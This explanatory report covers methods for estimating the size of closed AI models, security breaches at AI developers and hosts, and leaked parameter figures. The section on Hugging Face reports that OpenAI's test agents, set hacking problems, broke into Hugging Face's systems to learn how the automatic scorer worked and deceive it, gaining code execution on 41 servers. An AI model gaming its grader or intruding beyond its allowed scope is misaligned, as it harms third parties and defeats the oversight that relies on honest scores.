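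| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The intervals are too wide to be very informative. The one for Fable 5 includes the industry estimate of 5 trillion parameters that the *Financial Times* reported, but also 1.2 trillion. At the top of the table, even these intervals are probably too narrow. The largest open model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the figure for GPT-5.5 assumes that the line stays straight up to nearly three times that size.

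There is some direct evidence that GPT-5.5 stores more knowledge than the largest open models. It answered 67 per cent of the sixth-tier questions correctly, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 46 per cent correctly with reasoning and 17 per cent without. But a developer can also raise this score by using more or better training text, so the higher score doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 is larger.

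The estimates for Anthropic's Opus models show how much a model's readiness to answer can affect the result. With reasoning off, they fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li doesn't believe that the models shrank. The later ones refuse to answer far more often, and his test counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge.

The problem is clearer in an older pair of Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent of the fifth-tier questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent. Their overall scores were 72.6 and 51.1 per cent, which by Li's formula correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Even if Anthropic had changed nothing except training the second model to admit doubt, its estimated size would have dropped more than twentyfold. Li therefore treats his estimates for cautious models as lower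 bounds.

The same weights can give very different size estimates depending on whether reasoning is on. V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher with reasoning, which multiplies its estimated size by about 12. Most models changed much less. Across 30 pairs of scores with reasoning on and off, the average gain was 2.3 points, which multiplies the estimate by 1.4. In 12 of the pairs, reasoning didn't help at all.

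### How the April estimates came apart

In April, Li had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated on Twitter. He scored the answers differently then: a right answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. The line for the open models was

accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 per cent, which gives

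log₁₀(parameters in billions) = (0.719 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 = 3.99

or about 9.8 trillion parameters. (The small difference from Li's own figure comes from rounding.) At 66.9 per cent, five points lower, the estimate would have been 4.5 trillion. Five points therefore change the answer by a factor of 2.2, wherever on the line the model sits. Because a wrong answer cost a point, a model could gain five points by getting just 35 more of the 1,400 questions right instead of wrong.

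Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) soon reran Li's code for *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found that it did not match his description. Li's paper stated that a model's score in a tier could fall below zero, but the code replaced every negative score with zero.

This mattered because small models often guess. A small model that got 5 per cent of a hard tier right and 80 per cent wrong should have scored −75 per cent, but the code recorded 0. Benjamin and Lawrence found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters averaged about 5 per cent with this floor and −39 per cent without it. The average for models above 500 billion parameters fell only from 57 to 51 per cent. Removing the floor therefore widened the gap in scores between small and large models, so the same lead over the open models implied a smaller difference in size. A five-point difference in accuracy now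 changed the size estimate by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.2.

They also found 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 concerned people who shared a name with another well-cited researcher. One Wikidata question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected "Greenland", but Alaska and the Antarctic also have capes of that name. Li's answer key gave one researcher's field as programming languages, although his best-known work is on databases, so a model that answered databases lost a point.

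After removing these questions and the floor, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They don't claim that these are the true sizes, and they present the change in the estimates as evidence that the method is unreliable.

A commenter asked why removing the floor should count as a correction, given that any scoring rule is arbitrary and Li's version predicted the sizes of open models better (R² was 0.917 with the floor and 0.815 without it). The objection is fair. Li's mistake was to describe one rule and use another. But choosing the rule that best fits the open models doesn't solve the problem. Benjamin and Lawrence also tried a smaller penalty for wrong answers, which fitted the open models better still, but they thought the resulting sizes for the closed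 models were too low.

Li accepted the criticism. In a reply published with their post, he wrote that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He recalculated GPT-5.5's size with and without the floor, with different penalties, and with all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

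The July version differs in three main ways. Li no longer penalises wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. He also excludes 89 ambiguous questions and reports intervals as well as single estimates. Excluding the questions moved the estimates for leading models by less than 5 per cent, so the ambiguous questions mattered much less than the scoring.

The new rule favors models that guess. GPT-4.1 hardly ever refuses a question it can't answer, while the later Claude models often do. With a two-point penalty for each wrong answer, Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion parameters, and the one for Opus 4.7 would rise from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves researchers with fewer settings to adjust until the answer looks right.

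Some of the change in the estimates between versions remains unexplained. In his reply to the critics, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 7.6 trillion parameters when wrong answers weren't penalized. In July he estimated 4.7 trillion under the same rule. The excluded questions can't account for a drop that large, so it probably comes from changes to the set of open models or to the graded answers. The abstract of the July paper still quotes the April fit.

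The general relationship has held up better than the individual estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, that newer open models know no more than older ones of the same size, and that total size predicts knowledge better than active size. They think Li overstates the advantage of total size, because the active sizes of the open models mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much. When they compared typical errors instead, predictions from active size were only about 13 per cent worse than those from total size.

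### Predicting the next word of Hamlet

Models differ in which obscure texts they were trained on, but nearly all were trained on the most famous ones many times. Nikolić therefore estimates a model's size from how accurately it continues famous texts. He used 37 of them, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, and added four recent, little-known works to test how well each model predicts text it has not memorised.

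From each of the 41 texts he took 100 fragments at each of six lengths, between 4 and 24 tokens. He asked the model for the next word in five differently phrased prompts and counted the fragment as correct if any of the five answers was right. That makes 41 × 6 × 100 × 5 = 123,000 prompts per model. These use a few million tokens of input and usually less than a million of output, about a hundred-thousandth of what NightVision needs.

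For each famous text and fragment length, Nikolić recorded the model's accuracy and the amount by which it exceeded the accuracy on the little-known works. This gives 444 numbers per model. He reduced them to a single index, *z*, with principal component analysis, a standard calculation that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. For 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

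parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62*z*)

An increase of 1 in the index corresponds to a model about 1.9 times as large. The fit had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size.

Nikolić also argues from the limits of memory, but capacity can't be what limits these models' recall. The Bible has about 800,000 words. At roughly 10 bits a word, it would fit in about 4 million parameters, and his smallest model has 8 billion. Larger models recall famous texts better, but a closed model may not follow the same pattern.

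The formula doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models. It underestimated 15 of the 16 that Nikolić tried, and it gave 198 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion. He therefore calculates only a lower bound for any model that might have this design, which includes every closed one. He does this in two ways and takes the higher result:

- **Half the estimate.** He divides the formula's result by two, because none of the dense models was further off than that.
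- **Comparison with dense models.** He checks whether the closed model is more accurate than a dense model of known size on consistently more of the texts than chance would allow. The largest dense model that it beats in this way sets the bound.

The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models, though they ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. Sixteen successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that failed for one model in ten would still pass such a test about 19 per cent of the time. Among the dense models, roughly one in ten of the comparisons that found one model larger than another was wrong.

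| Closed models | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |

The figures 405 and 111 recur because they are the sizes of dense models in the comparison. A closed model that beats the 405-billion-parameter one gets a bound of 405 billion whether it has 500 billion parameters or 5 trillion. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models stopped growing between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. MiMo-V2-Pro also got a bound of 111 billion, though it has nine times that many parameters.

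Nikolić had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o-series, because reasoning could help a model work out the next word without remembering it. For the same reason, his method would not work on GPT-6.1 Sol.

### From speed and price to size

Scores on knowledge tests depend mainly on a model's total parameter count, while running costs depend mostly on the number of active parameters. Outsiders can estimate those costs from the price and the speed at which the answer appears, both of which every customer sees. Ellis and colleagues used a different measurement, the time a model takes to process a long prompt, to estimate its depth.

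For every token a model generates, the chips running it have to read the weights it uses from memory. Suppose a service runs on eight chips that can each read 3 terabytes a second, and it sends a customer 100 tokens a second. The chips can then read at most 8 × 3 ÷ 100 = 0.24 terabytes per token. If each parameter takes one byte, the model can use no more than 240 billion parameters per token.

The price gives a second limit on the model's size. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40 per cent of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the developer charges $1 per million tokens, the price of one token covers 7.2 × 10¹¹ operations. At two operations per active parameter, that is enough for 360 billion active parameters.

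All the inputs in these two examples are invented, and an outsider would have to guess most of the real ones. If half the price is profit, the second estimate falls to 180 billion, and if the chips also run at only 20 per cent of capacity, it falls to 90 billion. Many services speed up answers by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. If each pass yielded three tokens, the first limit would rise to 720 billion. When a mixture-of-experts model processes different customers' tokens in one batch, those tokens use different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model at every step. The speed then no longer depends on the number of active parameters alone.

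In December 2024 Epoch AI estimated from speeds and prices that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and it warned that these figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Li thinks the uncertainty is at least that large, because such estimates depend on the hardware, the number of requests handled together, the precision of the weights and the software. His own estimates, based on what a model knows, have an interval no narrower, but their errors come from different sources, such as a model's refusals to answer rather than the provider's profit margin.

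### How well the methods agree

The fairest test would be a closed model whose developer later confirmed its size, but these researchers mostly checked their methods on open models. The results for three large mixture-of-experts models, in billions of parameters, were as follows.

| Model | True total | Li, April | Benjamin and Lawrence | Nikolić, estimate | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
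| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 | 90 | 104 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 | 434 | 405 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 | 667 | 405 |

(Nikolić tested later versions of the first two.) Every estimate in the table is too low except Li's April figure for Kimi K2.5, which was three times too high. Li had used Kimi K2.5 to sort the questions, which inflated its score. With the floor removed, the estimate fell to two thirds of the true size.

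The methods disagree much more about closed models. The next table, also in billions, uses Li's July formula. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the formula's inputs are the scores he reports, 62.2 and 65.4 per cent.

| Model | Li, July | Nikolić, estimate | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 245 | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 390 | 139 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 163 | 111 |
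| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 1,300 | 866 | 433 |

The two methods rank the models differently. Li's test puts GPT-4.1 considerably above Opus 4.6 in size, while Nikolić's puts it far below. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Li's figures are all above Nikolić's lower bounds. GPT-4.1's readiness to guess probably explains part of the difference in ranking. OpenAI may also have trained its models not to recite books, and Nikolić acknowledges that suppressing famous texts, for example over copyright, would make a model look smaller than it is.

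Two of these models have estimates from other methods. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion parameters falls between the two in the table, so the three approaches agree to within a factor of 3. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues guessed about 7 billion active parameters from the width they measured. That is close to Nikolić's 17 billion, but it is compatible with Li's 245 billion only if the model is a mixture of experts that uses a very small share of its parameters for each token, far smaller than Mixtral's share.

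Li's questions can also help an outsider who already knows one model's size from another source. Two versions of one model often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but unrelated models rarely do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 per cent of the hard questions that both got wrong, while the median for models from different developers was zero. Such a high rate suggests that both products run on the same weights and so have the same number of parameters. Many of these comparisons rest on fewer than 50 questions, though, and Benjamin and Lawrence did not check them.

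### Why the queries look ordinary

The attacks that measure width use requests that few other customers would send, such as millions of prompts with unusual logit biases or billions of samples of random characters. Li's test consists of 1,400 short questions about history, geography and computer science, and it needs only the text of the answers. A quiz company or a business choosing between models might send similar questions. An outsider can measure speed while using the model for something else, and can study prices without sending any queries.

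Nikolić's prompts are easier to recognise, since there are 123,000 of them and they repeat the same five instructions. But many businesses send large numbers of nearly identical prompts, for example to sort documents. Both researchers also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many developers, so their queries would have arrived alongside those of other users.

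A developer could search its logs for Li's published questions, but this would catch only someone who reused them word for word. Li says his software can produce a new set from the same public databases in a few hours. The developer could instead train the model to refuse obscure questions, which would make it look smaller, but customers who wanted the answers would notice.

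## Break-ins and exposed files: the incident record

An intruder can learn a model's size without reaching the weights, because the number also appears in code, documents and chat messages. Between 2023 and 2026, outsiders accessed all three kinds of record at OpenAI or Anthropic. None of them is known to have published a closed model's parameter count, but at least one took details of how OpenAI designed its technology.

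### Where developers record a model's size

Before training starts, engineers put the model's width, depth and number of experts into a configuration file, which the training program reads to create tables of weights of the right shape. The deployment settings, which divide the finished model's weights among the chips, depend on the same dimensions. The parameter count, or enough information to calculate it, can also appear in plans for buying chips, reports on experiments, and messages between colleagues about why a training run has slowed down.

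Many employees need some of these records for their work, but few need to copy the weights. The records are also so small that an intruder can read a dozen settings on a screen and write them down, without the large data transfer that could reveal a theft of the weights.

Some OpenAI employees thought the company's code was too open to their own colleagues. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who described years of internal complaints. They said anyone with access to the code could see the technical details behind many of the company's projects. For a language model, those details would very likely include the dimensions, since the training program can't run without them.

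OpenAI may have narrowed this access since then. By 2025 it had reportedly begun to limit employees to projects they were cleared for, and in August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one person. A spokesperson said OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

Chat is harder to compartmentalize than code. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI #192* that OpenAI and Anthropic both do most of their building on Slack, a commercial chat service, and hopes Anthropic will replace it before there is a disaster.

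### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it anonymously to the New York Times, whose article also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

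OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security, and the company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024.

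OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Employees were probably discussing the model on the forum in the months before, so the hacker may well have seen its size or some of its dimensions. This is a guess, because the published account doesn't list the stolen details. Still, of the incidents on record, this one is the most likely to have exposed a closed model's architecture.

The aftermath is also evidence of how long a group can keep a secret, because the details took more than a year to reach the press even though everyone at the April meeting knew about the intrusion. Some employees were alarmed by it. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He alluded to the breach on a podcast after OpenAI fired him. He says the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information,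 but that the real reason was political. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

### Security researchers inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI gained access to OpenAI's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they started at OpenAI's public developer forum and then used a flaw in the company's login system to get into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which they could reach the code repositories. To prove they had access without learning anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to submit a proposed change to OpenAI's main repository.

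The researchers then stopped and reported the flaws without studying or downloading the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme. If the repository revealed as much as OpenAI employees had complained it did, a less scrupulous intruder with the same access could probably have looked up the sizes of several models.

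In October 2026 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had entered Anthropic's internal systems. After its staff had tried for a few days without success, Cathedral deployed AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies.

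The agents reached sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting transcripts. They also reached Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Anthropic said that Cathedral had not accessed its source code, the weights or customers' conversations with Claude. That assurance doesn't cover the parameter count, which an employee could have mentioned in a meeting or a message. The transcripts and messages are the same kind of record as the forum posts that the hacker read at OpenAI in 2023.

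Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and both have an interest in the answer. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral, which sells AI-based security to companies and the US government, replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. The Post asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, to review the findings. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

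### Contractors and hosting companies

A developer's secrets are also at risk in the systems of the companies it works with. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited test release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a few members of a private online forum began using it the same day without permission. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group got in with the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic.

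The group also had to guess the model's online location. According to Fortune (2026), they based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. The leak at Mercor therefore helped outsiders misuse their access at another supplier.

Bloomberg revealed the group's access on 21 April, at most three weeks after it began, and reported that the group was still using the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

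With this access, the group could send prompts and read answers, as any customer of a released model can, but it did not get the model's architecture. It could have timed the answers or asked Li's questions about obscure facts when the public had no access to the model.

Companies that host models store more revealing material. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a criminal group had stolen billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. They reached those machines through the cloud company on 24 October and obtained internal data, datasets and other AI-related material.

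In the first breach, the intruders also gained access to some partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anyone who copied such a model's files could work out its dimensions from the shapes of its weight tables. The models apparently belonged to customers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If one of those companies rented servers from a host with similar weaknesses, an intruder could learn the size of its model without breaking into the company's own network.

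Intruders can take data from a hosting company for months without the company noticing. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who stole customers' prompts from three such companies. OpenRouter, the service through which Li and Nikolić sent their test questions, responded by removing 125 connections to models from its list of those eligible for "Zero Data Retention", a setting for customers who don't want anyone to store their prompts. Prompts don't contain a model's size, but an intruder who read a configuration file once would leave far less to notice than these attackers did.

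### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents problems from a test of hacking skill, some of which may have been unsolvable. According to the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, the agents found ways to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it (summarised in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

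The agents got into Hugging Face through the part of its service that processes datasets, then used credentials they found there to move into other internal systems over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

 

According to OpenAI's technical report, cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could run their own code on 41 production servers and fully controlled at least one. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

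Most of those models are open, so their parameter counts were never secret. Neither company reported that the agents had obtained a closed model's architecture, and the agents had no evident reason to look for one. The breach matters here mainly because Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after the attack's peak ended. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July.

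### Files that Anthropic published by mistake

An intrusion involves getting past a barrier such as a login, whereas in an accidental publication the developer leaves a file without one, so anyone who finds it can read it. The difference matters for trade secret protection, which a developer can lose by publishing the secret.

Anthropic made two such mistakes within a week in March 2026. The first exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files, including images, PDFs and draft web pages. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the system Anthropic used to manage its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Fortune asked a security researcher at the University of Cambridge to assess the material, then told Anthropic about it on 26 March. Anthropic closed off access and attributed the exposure to human error.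 It is not publicly known how long the files had been open.

One of them was a draft announcement of Mythos. The draft introduced a new tier of models, "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). It also described Mythos as expensive to run.

This is the clearest information about a closed model's size in any of these incidents, but it is only a comparison. If "larger" refers to the total parameter count, Nikolić's lower bound of 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 also applies to Mythos. Li's July estimate for Opus 4.6 has such a wide interval that the comparison doesn't narrow the range for Mythos much.

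A few days later, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. It had uploaded the original code to a public platform for sharing software, along with the finished version that customers run. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had made a similar mistake with an early version in February 2025. Anthropic called the new leak a packaging error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

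Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought the code could help sophisticated outsiders understand the architecture of Anthropic's models and how the company deploys them. But the code seems unlikely to reveal the parameter count. It belongs to the "harness", the software around the model that sends it prompts and lets it use other tools. The harness reaches the model through an API, so its code doesn't need to specify the model's width or depth. The files did contain further evidence of the new model's internal name, Capybara, and Paz inferred from them that Anthropic might sell a fast and a slow version.

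### How AI changes the cost of a break-in

The Hacktron researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI use and got into OpenAI in less than 72 hours, according to Infobae. That sum is less than a hundredth of what a NightVision measurement typically costs, but it leaves out the pay of three skilled people, who carried out much of the attack by hand. They also used a less restricted version of Claude that Anthropic provides to approved security researchers, and a criminal would have to get similar help elsewhere.

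The speed of improvement may matter more than the price. The researchers failed to build a crucial part of the attack with Claude Opus 4.8, then succeeded with the newer Opus 5. At Anthropic, Cathedral's staff tried for days and failed, then its agents succeeded within 12 hours. That is close to a direct comparison of people and AI on the same target. However, the staff's attempts may have taught Cathedral where to point the agents, and the account of those attempts comes from a company that sells such agents.

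AI also makes it easier to sustain an attack. METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had exchanged messages with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that such tools make it easier to carry out a broad, patient attack in many stages.

AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it said would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. If a developer's monitoring improves as fast as attackers' tools, its systems may be no easier to break into than before. The 2026 incidents don't settle whether monitoring is keeping up, since one target's monitoring caught the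 attack, while another target learned from the attackers that it had been attacked.

### What the public record leaves out

| Incident | How it came to light | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Anonymous sources told the press | Unknown for OpenAI, over a year for the public |
| OpenAI's code, July 2026 | The researchers reported it | Fixed within 14 hours of their report |
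| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Its own monitoring | Days |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Its own monitoring in part, then Cathedral's report | Access ended the same day, by Anthropic's account |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Bloomberg's report | Up to three weeks |
| Three hosting companies, 2026 | Outside researchers | Months |
| Anthropic's unpublished files, March 2026 | Fortune and security researchers | Unknown |
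| Claude Code's source, March 2026 | A post on X | Unknown |

The targets' own monitoring clearly helped uncover only two of these eight incidents. Most of the others became public because researchers, journalists or the intruders revealed them. Someone who broke in to learn a model's size for a rival would have strong reason to keep quiet, so the intrusions most relevant to this question are the least likely to appear in the table.

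Companies can also keep quiet about intrusions they discover, as OpenAI did in 2023. Their public statements usually address customer data, source code and weights, because these matter most to customers and investors. A company could truthfully say that an intruder took none of these even if the intruder had read the parameter count in a chat message.

No one publishes the number of failed attempts either, so it is impossible to calculate a success rate. Two security companies got into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The success rate would be 50 per cent if four companies had tried, but 0.5 per cent if 400 had. Both security companies also worked under programmes that reward people for finding flaws, so they could probe their targets with much less fear of prosecution than a criminal.

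The absence of a published parameter count is also weak evidence. The record includes six incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, counting the Claude Code leak of February 2025. Even if these six were a fair sample and none had revealed a parameter count, up to 39 per cent of such incidents could still reveal one, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

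## Leaks, theft, recruitment and coercion: court cases and press reports

Someone who knows a closed model's size can reveal it by accident in conversation, leak it on purpose, take it with them when they leave the company, sell it, or give it up under threat. Leaked figures for leading closed models are in circulation, but the developers haven't confirmed them. The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved information about chips and data centres, and the recorded bribery cases involved other kinds of technology company. No published case shows that anyone coerced an employee of a leading AI laboratory into revealing a secret.

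### Where the figure for GPT-4 came from

The most widely repeated estimate of a closed model's size is about 1.8 trillion parameters, for GPT-4. OpenAI has never confirmed it. Nobody has publicly identified who first passed it on, so it could have started as a careless remark or a deliberate leak.

Early rumours about GPT-4's size varied widely. In January 2023 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the claim that it would have 100 trillion parameters, and he called it "complete bullshit". In March the news site Semafor put the figure at 1 trillion in an article about OpenAI's history, for which it had spoken to eight people familiar with the story.

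The current figure for GPT-4's size, 1.76 trillion parameters, dates from June 2023. George Hotz, a programmer who runs a small AI hardware company, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Hotz had never worked at OpenAI and did not name a source. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the programming library PyTorch, then wrote on Twitter that he might have heard the same. He guessed that people passed such information around but did not want to say it publicly.

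In July the research company SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed description. It gave GPT-4 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any one token, plus about 55 billion parameters in the attention blocks that all tokens share. In billions, that makes

total ≈ 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831

active ≈ 2 × 111 + 55 = 277

Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the number of experts but almost agree about the total. Two of SemiAnalysis's 111-billion-parameter experts add up to 222 billion parameters, so Hotz's figure of 220 billion per expert may be a garbled version of the same information. If so, the similar totals don't confirm each other.

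We can also check SemiAnalysis's figures against each other. With 120 layers, each with the usual 4 × width² attention weights and 8 × width² feed-forward weights, 55 billion attention parameters imply a width of about 10,700, and experts of 111 billion imply about 10,750. These widths nearly match, but anyone who knew the usual proportions could have invented figures that fit them. SemiAnalysis also reported that GPT-4 used a kind of attention with roughly half as many weights. If so, the figures fit only if the experts also had fewer weights than usual for their width.

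The best support for the total came in March 2024, when Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, told an audience that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. NVIDIA makes the chips that OpenAI used, so some of its staff probably had good reason to know. But the figure had already been public for eight months, and Huang did not say where he got it. His remark makes 1.8 trillion more likely, but it is not a confirmation from OpenAI.

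### The leak of PaLM 2's size

In May 2023, within a week of Google announcing PaLM 2, the American broadcaster CNBC reported from internal documents that the model had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had withheld both numbers. The leak was almost certainly deliberate, because whoever showed CNBC the documents must have meant the contents to come out.

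Google did not confirm the figures, but they agree with what it did publish. Its report described the largest PaLM 2 model as significantly smaller than the largest PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, but trained with more computing power. At six operations per parameter for each token, the leaked figures give

6 × (340 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so the same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The leaked model is smaller than PaLM and took about three times as much computation to train, which is consistent with Google's description.

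### Two papers from Microsoft

In October 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on CodeFusion, a small model for writing computer programs. One table compared it with other models and listed gpt-3.5-turbo at 20 billion parameters. The researchers did not call the number an estimate or cite a source. Microsoft very probably has permission to know the sizes of OpenAI's models, so readers paid attention, and many took the number for an accidental disclosure.

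The authors soon withdrew the paper from the preprint server. In the withdrawal notice, they described the figure as "inappropriately sourced conjecture" from a Forbes article that they had failed to cite, and said they had no direct knowledge of the model's size. Forbes published the article in February 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI began selling gpt-3.5-turbo through its API.

There is little reason to treat the figure as inside information, because the explanation cites a public article that anyone can check. Even so, a company that had leaked a real secret might also withdraw a paper and offer an innocent explanation. The figure could still be roughly right, since Nikolić's test gave a similar size, though Li's gave a far larger one.

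In December 2024 researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington published MEDEC, a test of whether language models can find errors in medical notes. They listed approximate sizes for several closed models alongside the results. They said that the developers had not disclosed the exact numbers and that most of the figures were estimates, included to put the models' performance in context. Many people who repeated the list online left out this caveat.

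| Model | MEDEC | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion | 1.8 trillion (SemiAnalysis) |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 20 billion (CodeFusion paper, for gpt-3.5-turbo) |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 200 billion (Epoch AI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion | 400 billion (Epoch AI) |
| o1-preview | 300 billion | |
| o1-mini | 100 billion | |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion | |

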